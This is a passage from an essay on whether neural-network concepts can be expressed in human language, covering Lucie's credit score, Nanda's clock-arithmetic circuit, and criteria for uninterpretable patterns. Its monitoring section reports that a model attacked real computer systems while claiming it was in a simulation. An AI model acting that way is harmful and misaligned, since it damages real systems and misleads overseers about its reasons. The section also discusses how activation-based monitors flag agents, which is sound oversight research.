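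Cappelen and Dever show how easily we can add a word to our language. We could define "gloobish" as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". This definition is good English, but we learn nothing about the feature from it. They contrast "gloobish" with a word that means the feature itself because its users defer to the machine, as we defer to experts about technical terms. Such a word would bring the concept into our language, but they aren't sure we can defer in this way to something that may know nothing.

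In *How to Speak an Alien Language* (2026), Richardson argues that such borrowing is always possible in principle. If angels had a word, "flurg", we could introduce our own word for whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund had objected that our word wouldn't represent the thing in the same way as theirs. Richardson thinks we could stipulate the way of representing too, by giving our word whatever structure matters in the angels' word. If so, human languages can represent anything that any language can.

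Richardson still allows for alien languages. *How to Speak an Alien Language* defines a language as alien if understanding it directly takes mental abilities that human languages don't require. We might know what the angels' words refer to and still be unable to think the thoughts they express. The problem is then that we can't learn some concepts, rather than that they can't be expressed, as Nagel's example of people with a permanent mental age of nine had already suggested.

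### Stating a program and grasping a concept

Because a network is a finite program, anyone who has its weights can state exactly when one of its patterns is active. This is a stronger guarantee than effability, the thesis that every thought can be expressed in language, because it doesn't depend on any theory of language. It settles whether the network's concepts can be expressed, unless expressing a concept takes more than stating a procedure for applying it.

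In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a woman called Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 neurons and its roughly 150,000 connections, then lets her watch it process her case. Lucie points to a neuron that has produced the number 13,483 and asks how it relates to her creditworthiness. The bank replies that the number doesn't mean anything by itself, so she still doesn't know what counted against her, even though she has seen the entire calculation.

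A translation should let someone sort new cases as the network does and see what follows from the result. A printed program meets the first requirement in principle. If the network has 7 billion weights, though, a person doing one multiplication every ten seconds would need more than 2,000 years to work out one word of output. Faster calculation would remove that obstacle, but it would not meet the second requirement. Lucie could follow every step and would still have to rerun the calculation to find out whether paying off a credit card would help.

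Someone can state a program without grasping the concept behind it, although stating it can be a first step. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network, which they had trained only on sums and answers, did addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 30 is 17 because the count starts again after 113. The weights gave no obvious sign of a method, and anyone who looked for digits and carrying would have found neither.

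The network had learned to add by rotation. It treated each number as an angle, so that 100 was 100/113 of a full turn and 30 was 30/113. Together these make one full turn and 17/113 of another, which is the angle for 17. The network represented angles by their sines and cosines, and combined them using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

It then compared the combined angle with the angle for each possible answer. The cosine of the difference between them is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. With a single wheel, the answer 18 would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network therefore used several wheels that turned at different speeds. If a second wheel made 40/113 of a turn for each hour, 18 would score −0.61 on it. The total would be 2 for the right answer and 0.39 for 18.

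When the researchers removed the few speeds that the network relied on, its answers became far less accurate, while removing the others did no such harm. Pierucci and colleagues cite a related finding that language models use their circular arrangements of weekdays and months for similar arithmetic.

Before anyone recognised the sines and cosines, this method might have looked like a good candidate for a xeno-representation, because it was stable and affected the answers but did not resemble the way people add. Trigonometry then made it easy to teach. The case was favourable because the network was tiny, the researchers knew what it was computing, and mathematicians had worked out the necessary ideas centuries earlier. A network whose method relied on mathematics nobody had invented would be a harder test.

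### What would count as a finding

Pierucci and colleagues propose three requirements for a pattern to count as a candidate. Researchers must be able to find the pattern again in different contexts, changing it must affect what the model does, and attempts to interpret it must give weak or unstable results while the pattern stays stable. To guard against coincidence, they would compare the effects of changing the pattern with those of random changes of the same size, and test them on new data with a procedure fixed in advance. They recommend using more than one method to find the pattern, because Menon and colleagues found that the features a sparse autoencoder produces can depend heavily on how researchers train it.

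The third requirement needs a standard for how much effort to describe a pattern is enough. One labelling program's failure is weak evidence that a pattern is beyond human expression. The evidence would be more convincing if longer descriptions, combinations of features, mathematical formulas and new words also failed. Researchers should judge every attempt by whether people who learn the description can sort new cases and predict the effects of changing the pattern. They should also try teaching the pattern from examples. A low reconstruction score wouldn't be enough, because it can have many other causes.

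If all of these attempts to express a pattern failed, we would know only that people couldn't express it yet. That would be an important finding, but more failures wouldn't prove that people never could, because the next attempt might use an idea that nobody has had. Mathematics can't generally prove it either. No general method can calculate the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary pattern, so we usually can't prove that a short one doesn't exist. Even a short description might be of no use to people, so length alone wouldn't determine whether they could express the pattern.

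To show that people could never express a machine concept, we would need evidence about human limits as well as about the network. For instance, psychologists might show that using a certain concept requires holding 50 independent quantities in mind at once, and that no diagram, notation or training could reduce the number. Even then, a language might be able to state the concept, though people couldn't learn it.

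### Monitoring a pattern that nobody can interpret

Safety tests check for behaviour that people already have names for, such as deception or seeking power. Pierucci and colleagues worry that a model's actions might depend on a distinction that nobody thought to test for. They cite a case in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems while writing repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Making it clearer that the systems were real didn't reliably stop the attacks. The case shows that a model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to what it will do, but Pierucci and colleagues stress that it isn't evidence of a xeno-representation.

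Researchers could monitor a nameless pattern without interpreting it. They could record when it is active, stop an agent for review when the pattern becomes unusually strong, or suppress the pattern and see whether harmful actions become less common. They could also check whether one agent's messages trigger the pattern in another agent, which might reveal an influence that isn't visible in the text.

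Reviewers would find the alarms harder to use if they didn't know what the pattern meant. Suppose it is active in 90 of 100 sessions in which an agent breaks its rules, and in 1,000 of 100,000 ordinary sessions. An alarm triggered by the pattern would catch 90% of the violations, but only 90 of its 1,090 warnings, or about 8%, would be real. If reviewers knew that the pattern meant "someone else's password is visible", they could quickly dismiss a session in which the agent had merely seen one. Without that knowledge, they would have to investigate each warning from scratch.

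A partial interpretation could help. Cappelen and Dever consider a machine that has no concept of injury and so can't follow a rule against injuring people. They suggest looking among the machine's own concepts for one that depends on facts about human flourishing, even if it doesn't match ours. Researchers might likewise learn that a pattern they can't name responds to something about harm before they can identify what it responds to.

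Predicting what a pattern will do is the larger difficulty. One that preceded rule-breaking in last month's tests may do something else in a new task, and people who don't know what it represents have little basis for guessing when that will happen. They would need to repeat the tests whenever the model's training or tasks changed.
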